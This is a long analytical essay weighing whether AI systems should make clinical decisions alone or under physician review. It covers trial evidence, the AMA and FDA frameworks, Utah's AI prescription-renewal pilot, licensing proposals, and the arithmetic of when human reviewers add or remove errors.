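The other complaint about current medicine is that people often cannot get care. AMN Healthcare, a medical staffing company, found in its *2025 Survey of Physician Appointment Wait Times* that new patients in 15 large American cities waited an average of 31 days for an appointment. If our patient's chest tightness comes from narrowed arteries, a month's wait is dangerous. An AI could question her tonight and tell her how urgently she needs to be seen.

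Requiring a human decision limits how much patients benefit from the software's speed. A doctor who spends five minutes on each case can approve about 12 an hour, however fast the software works. When more patients than that arrive, they have to wait for the doctor, and the clinic can shorten the wait only by hiring more doctors or by giving each case less thought. Giving each case less thought is cheaper, and it turns the decision into the kind of automatic approval that defenders of human judgement say is worthless.

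For people with no doctor, AI should be compared with no help at all, or with whatever they can find online. This group could be very large. *Tracking Universal Health Coverage* (2023), by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, estimated that about 4.5 billion people, more than half of the world's population, lacked full coverage of essential health services. An AI could help many of them even if it were no better than a good physician. Where no human is available to make the final decision, requiring one would protect patients from the AI's errors but leave their disease untreated.

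This is probably the best moral argument for autonomy, but it is easy to apply too broadly. It justifies AI alone where the alternative is no care, and offers little support for it where patients already have a doctor who can use AI. It also depends on diagnosis being what people lack. Our patient would still need a CT scan and a prescription, and someone in a town with no clinic might have no way to get either. An AI that tells such a person she may have heart disease has helped her less than its accuracy score suggests.

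The case for speed applies only partly to insurance. An instant approval helps a patient because it gives her the same coverage as one that takes a week of careful review, but an instant denial helps her only if it lets her appeal sooner.

### Which premises are evidence, and what "better" means

The evidence for the first premise is substantial, but most of it comes from simulations. Emanuel and his co-authors largely concede Whyte's complaint about this, according to Medical Economics. They also acknowledge that a few studies since 2024 found physicians as good as AI or better, including at diagnosing an intermittent heart-rhythm disorder and cases with unusual features. Eric Topol went further and said that the claim "remains unproven" because the studies were not based on real-world medicine. A few were, including one cited in the article that compared AI and physicians on 461 real patient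 visits. AI's treatment recommendations were optimal 77.1% of the time and the physicians' 67.1%, but the study rated only the recommendations and did not measure how the patients fared.

The article dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, on the ground that 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. According to epocrates, the models in the article's favourable studies are also out of date. There is some reason to treat the two differently, because if an old model beats doctors, a better one probably will too, while an old model's failure is only weak evidence about later models. But anyone who reasons this way can dismiss every failure as soon as a new model comes out. Rerunning the failed tests on current models would be more convincing.

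The second premise is a forecast that AI will keep improving while doctors lose skill. The improvement is hard to doubt. The loss of skill is less certain, although there is some evidence of it among doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI. Emanuel told Southwick that hospitals will need skilled doctors who can work without AI when a cyberattack or a power cut takes the computers down. He does not resolve a problem this raises, since it is unclear where those doctors would get their practice if AI makes the decisions on every normal day.

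The third premise is also empirical, but it generalises from an average. A team can do worse than AI on average and still do better on cases that people can identify in advance, such as the unusual ones on which doctors have done about as well as AI.

Whether AI does better depends on the measure, which changes from task to task. History-taking was judged by physicians' opinion of the conversation, diagnosis by whether the right disease came first on a list, and treatment by agreement with guidelines. The treatment measure favours a system that is good at following guidelines and penalises a doctor who departs from one for a good reason. For chronic disease, the article reports a result closer to what patients care about. In a randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than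 56 days with standard care.

*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, a commentary on the article, compares these measures with those that hospitals have used for decades to improve quality. Hospitals learned that staff could score better on a measurable process, such as following a guideline, without patients doing any better. Ranji points to a recent trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an LLM that advised clinicians improved the written diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed. Because the trial tested AI only as an adviser, a supporter of letting AI decide alone could blame the clinicians for ignoring good advice, but that explanation would need testing.

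Whyte's broader objection to Owens is that performing a diagnostic test isn't the practice of medicine, which he calls "an art". He may be right about what counts as practicing medicine, but a patient could reasonably want the more accurate diagnosis either way.

### The authors' interests

Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in his son Neal's company, Curai. Both men would probably gain if regulators allowed AI to practise alone. Neal Khosla has also written that he founded Curai to prove that AI could outperform humans at the core cognitive work of medicine, so he already had a view before the review began.

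They forecast a larger role for AI acting alone than their present business gives it. Curai keeps a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases. In *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, an essay written with a co-author, Khosla rejects the principle that doctors must always have the final say. But he discloses that he has invested in a start-up where doctors supervise AI assistants, and he acknowledges that this may be a perfectly good way to deliver care.

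Prasad responds to complaints about these interests by saying that most essays in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they recommend, and that he would be happy to see each one paired with a rebuttal by someone with no conflict. This is a sensible remedy. The AMA and the ACP also have an interest, because they represent physicians, whose work and income are at stake. An author's investments don't make a premise false, but they are a good reason to look hard at the author's judgment calls, which in this article are which studies to count and how confident to be in the forecast.

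More trials would help with both, but Emanuel told Southwick that the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment is holding back tests of AI in real clinics. Meanwhile, a hospital could run the AI alongside its doctors without anyone acting on its output, and later compare both sets of diagnoses with what the patients turned out to have. That would test the first premise on real patients at little risk to them. It could not show whether patients live longer when AI decides, because that would require letting AI make the decisions.

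## The case for granting AI authority task by task

The middle position is that whether a human must decide depends on the task, the evidence that AI can do it, and how much harm a failure would cause. A hospital taking this view might let software renew a blood pressure prescription by itself but leave the decision to operate to a surgeon and the patient.

The task-by-task view is close to the view that AI should decide alone wherever it does better, and Emanuel's own forecast covers only some tasks. But he and his co-authors argue mainly from accuracy. People who favor going task by task also want to know how serious the mistakes are, whether anyone would notice them in time, and whether the evidence comes from the kind of clinic that will use the software.

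Taking harm into account can change the verdict on a second opinion. With an AI that got 20 of every 1,000 cases wrong, the imaginary reviewer described earlier removed 10 errors and added about 20. If the 10 were missed heart attacks and the 20 were unnecessary blood tests, she would still be worth keeping. She helps while

e × c × H > (1 − e) × w × h

where H is the average harm from an AI error that she corrects, h is the average harm from an error that she introduces, and the other letters mean what they did before. For this reviewer the break-even point comes when H is about twice h.

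*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* turns similar considerations into a procedure for hospitals. Staff divide the work into tasks and sort each by its clinical risk, its urgency, how easily someone can verify the output, and how much it depends on a physician's judgement of the context. One tier holds tasks that nobody may delegate to AI, including some that could cause irreversible harm. So someone who favours granting authority task by task can agree with the American College of Physicians about particular decisions while rejecting its general rule.

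### The scale from A0 to A4

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, November 2026) divides AI's authority into five levels. It assigns a level to each combination of task and action within the workflow where the software operates, so one product can have a high level when it renews a prescription and a lower one when it proposes a new drug. For the 67-year-old with the tight chest, the levels might look like this.

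| Level | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Presents information | Displays her cholesterol results from the past ten years |
| A1, advisory decision support | Recommends something to the clinician | Suggests a CT scan of her heart |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action and waits for approval | Fills in the order for the scan, which goes out once the doctor approves it |
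| A3, bounded delegated action | Acts alone within set limits | Renews her blood pressure tablets if her recent readings fall within a range that the doctor chose |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manages care over time and adapts the plan | Runs her blood pressure treatment for a year, changing drugs and ordering tests as new readings arrive |

Liu and Liu call the line between A1 and A2 the action-enablement boundary. At A1, a doctor who agrees with the software still has to write the order. At A2, the order is already written, and the software releases it only after the doctor gives explicit, informed approval for that case. A human decides at both levels, but a finished order makes it easier to agree without thinking.

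The dispute over a final human decision begins at the delegation boundary, between A2 and A3. From A3 upwards, nobody has to approve each case as it arises, so these levels are autonomous in the sense used so far. People still decide in advance what the software may do and when it must stop. A doctor who sets those limits for a hundred patients has made a real decision, but she has not judged whether today's renewal is right for any one of them.

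Hospitals already have tools close to this boundary. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes a product from Epic, a maker of medical records software, that can fill in sets of orders. It also describes inbox tools that, in some configurations, send replies to patients.

Liu and Liu want a clinic to keep an "automation scope of practice" for each permission, recording what the software may do and under what conditions, much as professional rules do for a nurse. They also want a safety case that uses evidence from that clinic to justify the permission and states the remaining risks. If the conditions are no longer met, the clinic would block the action, lower the level or suspend the permission. Liu and Liu do not treat A4 as a goal and accept that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a task. Their scale is a proposal, and researchers have not yet tested whether different people would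 classify the same system the same way.

A4 is still mostly hypothetical. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), which uses its own three-level scale, finds that no current system runs a clinical workflow from start to finish. Narrower automation is further along. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classifies 184 of 8,532 registered studies, about 2%, as tests of systems that change, for example, an infusion rate or a ventilator setting without a person authorising each adjustment.

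### The AMA's October framework

On October 13, 2026, the AMA released a framework for agentic AI, which carries out tasks rather than only answering questions. Its central principle, as quoted in a legal summary co-written by Aarathi Kallur, is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance".

A clinic that wants software to renew prescriptions would first define the task, the patients and the setting. It would then check the evidence of how well the software performs on patients like the clinic's, and apply a stricter standard if a failure could do serious harm. Next, it would decide what the software may do and who supervises it. Finally, it would assign accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. The AMA recommends frequent review of both the evidence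 and the authority based on it.

Under this framework, good results could justify less supervision and bad results more, whereas a rule that a physician always decides stays the same however good the evidence becomes. The framework refers to "human or institutional" oversight, so a monthly committee audit of results might be enough for some functions. A physician would not automatically be blamed for software she neither chose nor controlled. But the framework is not binding, and a cautious hospital could work through all four headings and still have a doctor approve everything.

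The AMA also still holds its older position. Earlier in 2026 it adopted a policy that AI tools for diagnosis, prescribing and care management must integrate with a physician-led team, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. The older and newer positions are compatible only if a physician-led team may delegate a task and then stop approving each case.

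The AMA has proposed a way for hospitals to bill for analyses that algorithms produce without a physician at the point of care. National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition* reports that nursing organisations object because bedside nurses still cannot bill separately for their own work.

### A licence to practise

*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, published in *JAMA* on April 29, 2026, proposes licensing AI systems that treat patients without a clinician reviewing each case. Alon Bergman, a health-policy researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote it with Wachter and Emanuel and explained the details in an interview with Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute.

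His example was a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians. The AI would first have to score at least as high as the median recent human candidate on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination, and pass any relevant specialty exams. It would then work in the clinic under supervision, as a newly qualified doctor does during residency, with human clinicians reviewing its cases until it had treated a set number of patients adequately. After that, it would get a licence limited to a defined scope in that setting. For instance, it might be allowed to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician. The licence would last one or two years. The AI would be monitored throughout, and would hand over cases that looked serious or fell outside its scope.

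Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, paid for by developers' fees, to issue the licences. Its certification would bind the states, which would keep control of matters such as supervision and enforcement. Bressman, Shachar and Stern argued for treating AI like a clinician before Bergman's team did, in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks. Bressman and his colleagues argue that an LLM that can do a much wider range of tasks doesn't fit that system well.

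The exams are probably the weakest part of the plan. Leading LLMs already do very well on these kinds of questions, so the requirement would exclude few of them. We can also infer less from an AI's high score than from a person's. A person who passes has spent years around patients, so examiners can assume many abilities they never test. The supervised period would have to provide most of the evidence, and a clinic without physicians would need to find reviewers elsewhere.

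Wachter and Emanuel disagree about whether AI will do better without doctors, but they were both able to sign this proposal because it doesn't depend on who is right. Licences will widen as results come in if Emanuel is right, and many will stay narrow if Wachter is. The plan does assume, however, that AI should act alone in some cases. Bergman told Penn LDI that only autonomous AI can expand the supply of care enough, because AI that assists doctors can only help the existing ones provide more care.

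### Eye screening and insulin

The oldest well-known example of delegated diagnosis is screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which analyses photographs of the retina in primary care clinics and gives one of two results: refer the patient to an eye specialist, or screen again in a year. No clinician has to interpret the photographs before the clinic acts on the result. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) enrolled 900 patients. The software caught 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the rest.

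The task suits delegation because it is narrow. The software checks for one disease in adults who have no earlier diagnosis of it, and it doesn't treat anyone. A false alarm usually leads to a visit to a specialist. A missed case is worse, but the next year's screening may catch it. Clinics now use the same product under the name LumineticsCore, along with several competitors. Uptake was slow at first. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Kevin Wu and colleagues, 2023) found that claims for AI retinopathy exams had passed 10,000 by June 2023, in a country where more than 30 million people have diabetes.

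Insulin is riskier, since too much can kill. UpDoc (2026), a California company, announced in June that the FDA had cleared its LLM-based system, which adjusts insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes within physician-approved limits. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* dates the clearance to 2025 and adds that the system can withhold advice or direct patients to seek help. UpDoc reported first deployments at four health systems but gave no results for their patients. The randomised trial mentioned earlier, of a voice-based insulin AI, suggests that the approach can work.

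The FDA has since cleared an app that needs less input from clinicians. DreaMed Diabetes' *DreaMed Receives FDA Clearance for MODI* (2026), a company announcement from September, describes software that uses glucose monitor readings to recommend doses directly to adults with type 2 diabetes. No clinician has to choose the initial settings or approve each change. It isn't obvious where MODI belongs on Liu and Liu's scale. It only makes recommendations, which suggests A1, but the patient who receives them may have no way to check them.

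### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's programme is the most disputed of these. State and federal laws do not allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA signalled it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The start-up Doctronic runs the system. After a patient confirms that they are in Utah, the AI reviews their prescription history, asks clinical questions, and either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician.

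Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a programme in which AI renews prescriptions for 190 common drugs, excluding pain medicines, ADHD drugs and injectables. Physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, after which the AI may renew prescriptions in that class by itself. It cannot start a new prescription or change a treatment plan.

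TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the results the state published for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a lab result. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, and physicians judged 69% of these referrals appropriate and the rest overcautious.

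These results come from the programme's first phase, in which a physician reviews every recommendation (A2 on Liu and Liu's scale), so they do not show how patients fare when AI renews prescriptions alone. They also look less impressive than Doctronic's report to Utah's regulators that its AI matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. The company reviewed those cases itself, and they involved a different task, which is a good reason to want evidence about the task the AI will do.

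### The FDA's discussion paper

In August 2026 the FDA asked for public comments on how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or other content. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, sorts devices by how independently they act and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the levels of independence as running from information that doesn't direct anyone, through information that does, to supervised and then fully autonomous action. A device that prescribes drugs on its own would rank high on both independence and seriousness.

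The FDA (2026) also outlines a competency assessment, inspired by the way physicians qualify, in which a developer would first test the device on benchmarks outside the clinic and then confirm its performance in clinical use. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That would bring useful tools to patients sooner, but some patients would be treated while the evidence was still being collected.

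None of this is policy yet, as the paper consists largely of ideas and 26 questions. Lawyers disagree about how much of it would need new legislation. The FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* argues that the suggestions for testing before sale fit existing processes, while the monitoring may need new powers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but asks the FDA to refine them.

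### Who decides that the evidence is enough

Anyone who judges the evidence has something to gain or lose from the answer. A clinic saves money if software can replace staff. In Utah, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy judged the evidence in a programme that officials also described as a way to support innovation. The state's Medical Licensing Board complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and asked for the programme to be suspended. But clinicians on a licensing board may be protecting their own profession. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for states, would forbid regulations that protect the economic interests of human incumbents. This addresses a real risk, but developers could also use the clause to challenge a limit that exists for good medical reasons.

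A national office would have more expertise than most clinics and some independence from both sides. But its income would come from the companies it regulates, as part of the FDA's does, and it couldn't determine how well a system works in each place. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, software meant to warn of a dangerous reaction to infection, to show that a vendor's good results may not hold for a hospital's own patients. He therefore wants every health system to test AI locally, which a large university hospital can do far more easily than the rural clinic in his example.

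Utah's 250 reviewed prescriptions per class can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If the AI made a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 renewals, there would be a 78% chance that none appeared in the first 250. Reviewers would need about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Still, 250 may be enough for a drug that rarely harms anyone.

### Whether narrow permissions widen

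Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep" in Utah, where a vendor could significantly change a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic's founders were in talks with officials in three other states in January, when the programme had barely begun.

The middle position is that authority should grow with good evidence, so wider permission isn't a failure in itself. MODI needs less from clinicians than UpDoc, but a different company makes it and the FDA cleared it separately. We should worry when permission widens without new evidence. This can happen without anyone applying for it, because a developer may replace the underlying model and leave the clinic relying on tests of the old one. It can also happen during a conversation, and the FDA is considering devices that begin by giving a patient information and end by directing what she does. It is also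 considering whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes the advice any less directive.

Licences that expire would help if regulators were willing to refuse renewal, but refusing could be hard in practice. Once a clinic has let its doctors go, withdrawing the AI's permission would leave patients with nobody to treat them, so regulators might tolerate poor results for longer than they should.

### Recognising a case that is out of bounds

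Some limits are easy to enforce. Ordinary software can check whether a drug is on a list of 190 or whether a dose exceeds a maximum without any medical judgement. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, raises a harder case in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*. A patient who comes for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician then considers whether the drug caused it. The AI has to recognise that such a renewal isn't routine, which is part of the judgement that the limits were meant to reserve for a doctor.

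Utah's figures allow a rough estimate of how often this works. Of every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended about 720 for renewal, and physicians wanted more information in about 65 of those. It referred the other 280, and physicians agreed with about 193 of the referrals. So physicians thought about 258 cases needed more attention, and the AI had referred three-quarters of them. The quarter it did not refer may have needed only a routine lab result. But physicians judged each case from information the AI had gathered, so they could not easily notice a symptom it had failed to ask about.

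*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans, Porter et al., 2025) proposes dividing authority within a single task, with AI acting alone on some cases and only assisting with others, according to set criteria. Software might clear the chest X-rays it is most confident are normal and leave the rest to a radiologist. This could save a good deal of time, but it relies on the software being less confident when it is wrong, and the software may be just as confident when it misses a tumour as when the lung is healthy. A hospital can check for this by sending a random sample of the cleared X-rays to a radiologist without telling her the software's conclusion.

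## Do human reviewers correct more AI errors than they add?

Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 cases right, and a doctor reviews all of them. She fixes three of the ten errors but changes five right answers to wrong ones. That leaves 88 right answers, two fewer than without her review.

As before, with an AI error rate of e, a reviewer who corrects a share c of the errors and spoils a share w of the right answers raises accuracy only if

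e × c > (1 − e) × w

For a reviewer to raise accuracy, c must be more than 9 times w if the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, and more than 49 times w if it is wrong in 2%. The doctor above corrects 30% of the AI's errors and changes about 5.6% of its right answers to wrong ones, so her c is a little over 5 times her w. She would raise accuracy only with an AI that was wrong in more than about 16% of cases. Rejecting a wrong diagnosis doesn't increase c if she replaces it with another wrong one.

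Harm can change the verdict, and so can delay. If H is again the average harm from an error that she corrects, h the average harm from one that she introduces, and d the average harm to each patient from waiting for her, review is worth having if

e × c × H − (1 − e) × w × h > d

Suppose the three errors she fixed were missed blood clots, the five she introduced were unnecessary scans, and a missed clot is ten times as bad as an unnecessary scan. Her review then prevents as much harm as 30 unnecessary scans would do and adds the harm of five. Before counting any delay, it does more good than harm, even though it makes the decisions less accurate. But all 100 patients have to wait for it. If the wait harms the average patient more than a quarter as much as an unnecessary scan would, the patients are better off overall without the review. The wait probably does very little harm for a routine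 prescription renewal, but for a suspected stroke, a few minutes could do more harm than the review prevents.

Few researchers measure c and w directly, but we can still tell whether reviewers help by subtracting the accuracy of the AI alone from the accuracy of doctors who use it. The difference equals e × c − (1 − e) × w. Many studies instead compare doctors who use AI with doctors who don't, which is a much easier test to pass. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people can pass it just by copying an AI that is more accurate than they are. In that case, there is little reason to involve them, apart from legal and ethical ones.

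### Doctors who use AI, compared with AI alone

In the best-known trial, Goh and colleagues (2024) had 50 physicians work through written cases with or without GPT-4. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians' median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

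The *JAMA* piece relies on this result, but it is weaker evidence against human review than it looks. The physicians chose what to ask a chatbot instead of reviewing a finished answer, while the researchers gave GPT-4 the whole case with a carefully written prompt. GPT-4 is also several generations old. The trial does show that doctors with access to a good model don't necessarily benefit from it.

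The *JAMA* piece also cites *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so most tested simpler software than LLMs, and many had nothing to do with medicine. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. Margondai and colleagues report that the combination did better than people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

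*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) addresses the objection that those systems are out of date by repeating the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35. The second figure is the relevant one here, but it comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself.

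The new analysis has other weaknesses. Checks of its automated process covered only 30 papers at each stage, and results vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular clinic. The comparison with the better partner is also strict. It counts cases where a poor AI misled a good doctor along with cases where a doctor made a good AI's answers worse, and choosing the better partner after seeing the results gives that partner a small advantage from luck. Still, two almost entirely separate sets of studies showed the same pattern, so old software probably doesn't explain it.

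Studies limited to medicine show similar results. Across 15 studies with 498 physicians, *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Feuerriegel, 2025) reports a gain of only 0.20 standard deviations for physicians who used LLMs over those who did not. In *RareLens* (2026), a test on rare diseases, physicians improved a good deal with the model's help but still did worse than the model alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians with an LLM did not consistently outperform the LLM alone. It also found no clear time savings, although only three studies had measured time.

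### A trial of treatment plans

Doctors may add more value in treatment than in diagnosis. Parsons and Rodman, for example, concede much of diagnosis to AI but want clinicians to keep treatment decisions. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026), of which Rodman is a senior author, tested treatment plans. Its cases are based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Specialists rated how much good or harm thousands of possible actions would do.

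In a randomised study the team ran in April 2026, 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases. They had ordinary references but no AI for two cases, a chat with GPT-5.4 for two, and any tool they liked for the other two. Software compared each plan with the specialists' ratings and counted a severe error 24 times as heavily as a mild one. This is one way to quantify H and h.

Physicians wrote modestly better plans when they could use AI, but leading models working alone scored higher. Many physicians hardly used the AI. Those who consulted GPT-5.4 sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case and left many appropriate recommendations from their chats out of their plans.

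Wu and colleagues also calculated how the physicians would have scored if they had kept their own plans and added everything GPT-5.4 recommended to them. They would have scored higher than they actually did, and higher than GPT-5.4's own advice in the chats. So the physicians knew useful things that were left out of the model's advice, and they could have contributed them without rejecting any of its recommendations.

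However, the scoring favours this strategy. More than 80% of AI systems' severe errors on these cases were omissions, so a longer plan usually scores better. The specialists rated only harm to the patient, not cost, so a doctor who ordered every test that GPT-5.4 mentioned would lose little on this scale but might run up a large bill. The software also tended to count an action as missing if the physician had implied it without writing it down. A doctor who writes short notes would therefore do worse on this test than in her clinic, though the instructions asked for complete plans.

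### What happens to overrides in real clinics

In the study of 461 virtual urgent care visits mentioned earlier (Zeltzer and colleagues, 2025), the AI questioned each patient and prepared recommendations, and a physician then saw the patient by video and made the decisions. Experts later preferred the AI's recommendations in 20.8% of visits and the physician's in 11.3%, and rated the rest as equal. These figures would directly measure harmful overrides only if every physician had read the AI's advice before departing from it. In that case, physicians would have made things worse about twice as often as they improved them.

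But Zeltzer's team did not know whether the physicians had read the advice, and a physician who never read it could not have overridden it. We therefore can't calculate c or w from the study. It is still good evidence that the AI's recommendations compared well with those of working physicians.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied 117,063 scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, as a hospital system introduced software that flags likely clots. Radiologists rejected 30% of the flags in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. When the software found no clot, radiologists disagreed with it in 2% to 3% of cases throughout.

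Radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them properly. The researchers cannot yet say which, and they cannot tell from the rejection rate alone, because the right rate depends on how many flags were false. According to a pooled estimate they cite, programs of this kind find 88% of clots and correctly clear 86% of scans without one. If one patient in ten had a clot, 1,000 scans would produce 88 true flags and 126 false ones. Radiologists who rejected only 12% of the flags would accept at least 100 false ones. The hospital's software was probably more accurate than that, but nobody can say whether 12% is too low without knowing the software's true error rate.

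Repeat scans provide some evidence of whether the overrides were right. Of 35,896 patients, 1,375 (under 4%) had another scan within 30 days, presumably because their doctors were still worried about them, so they may not be typical of the rest. Where the radiologist had originally diagnosed a clot that the software had not flagged, the radiologist and the software agreed that 54% of the repeat scans showed no clot. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment can also clear a clot within a month, so 54% is not an error rate. Where the radiologist had rejected a flag, the same disagreement never recurred on the repeat scan. This doesn't show who was right the first time, because the radiologist and the software could have agreed either that there was a clot or that there wasn't.

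Patient deaths stayed roughly level after the software arrived, while the number of these scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4. The lack of a clear rise in deaths is mildly reassuring about the falling rejection rate, although many other things affect whether a patient dies.

Some radiologists rejected half of the flags and others almost none. The hospital's system also recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over an alert. Those who did this for about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91% of the flags, while those who did it rarely and those who did it most often both agreed with 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who rarely did it were bypassing the software and those who did it most often were checking it closely. If they are right, a hospital that monitored only override rates could not distinguish its most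 careful reviewers from those who ignored the software.

### Automation bias

A reviewer who reads scans well alone may still fail to correct an AI's wrong answer. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made some of them wrong. Margondai and colleagues report that accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when the suggestion was wrong. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

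The radiologists' accuracy on mammograms with a wrong suggestion is c. A hospital could therefore be badly mistaken if it assumed that its radiologists would catch 80% of the AI's errors because they read about 80% of mammograms correctly. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, since nobody's treatment depended on the answers and the radiologists had little chance to learn that the "AI" was unreliable.

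Reviewers can also trust AI too little. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and on average the predictions did not make them more accurate. Telling doctors to be more sceptical of AI may therefore raise both the share of AI errors they correct (c) and the share of correct AI answers they change to wrong ones (w). Since c has to be many times larger than w when the AI is good, even a small rise in w can cancel a large rise in c. Reviewers need to get better at judging when to be sceptical, which is much harder to teach.

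### Deskilling

The value of c may also fall over the years if doctors lose the skills they need to notice errors. The main evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that experienced doctors in Poland performed *without* AI, before and after their clinics started using it for other patients. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures before and 22.4% after.

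Margondai and colleagues describe several objections to the study. It covered only 19 doctors. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find, and the researchers didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. Neither the average number of adenomas per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which would be surprising if the doctors had become worse. The study was also observational, so something else that changed over the same months could explain the result.

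It is plausible that doctors lose skill when they rely on AI, but the evidence so far is thin, and nobody knows whether relying on an LLM for diagnosis has this effect. If it does, a short trial will overstate how useful reviewers are, because it tests doctors who trained without AI. Doctors might lose skill more slowly if they regularly practised diagnosing without AI, as pilots practise flying by hand. A hospital could also use those sessions to measure whether its doctors' unaided accuracy is falling.

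### Who judges first

If automation bias comes from seeing the AI's answer, doctors could avoid it by forming their own opinion first. Everett and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial. Clinicians worked on diagnostic cases and saw the AI's opinion either before or after giving their own. The AI then summarised where the two opinions agreed and differed. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites the trial as evidence that clinicians working with AI do not automatically outperform AI alone.

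Clinicians got 85% right when the AI went first, 82% when they went first and 75% with ordinary references. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance. The AI alone got 90%, which was not statistically different from either. The result was better for doctors than in Goh's trial, perhaps because the summary made disagreements easy to notice, but there is still no sign that the clinicians improved on the AI.

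A 2026 analysis of 52 clinical studies, led by a different Liu from those behind the A0 to A4 scale, is also evidence against making doctors judge a case before they see the AI's output. According to the abstract, which HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* reproduces from a health-information forum, clinicians gained more when they looked at the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Clinicians working with AI rarely did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

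Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system called PULSE on 82 difficult hormone-related cases in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*. PULSE ranked the correct diagnosis first in 57.3% of them. Five junior specialists diagnosed the same cases alone, then saw PULSE's answers and could revise their own. Each specialist corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong diagnoses, and these corrections outnumbered the correct diagnoses they abandoned. Their final accuracy ranged from 47.6% to 56.1%, so all five improved but remained less accurate than PULSE.

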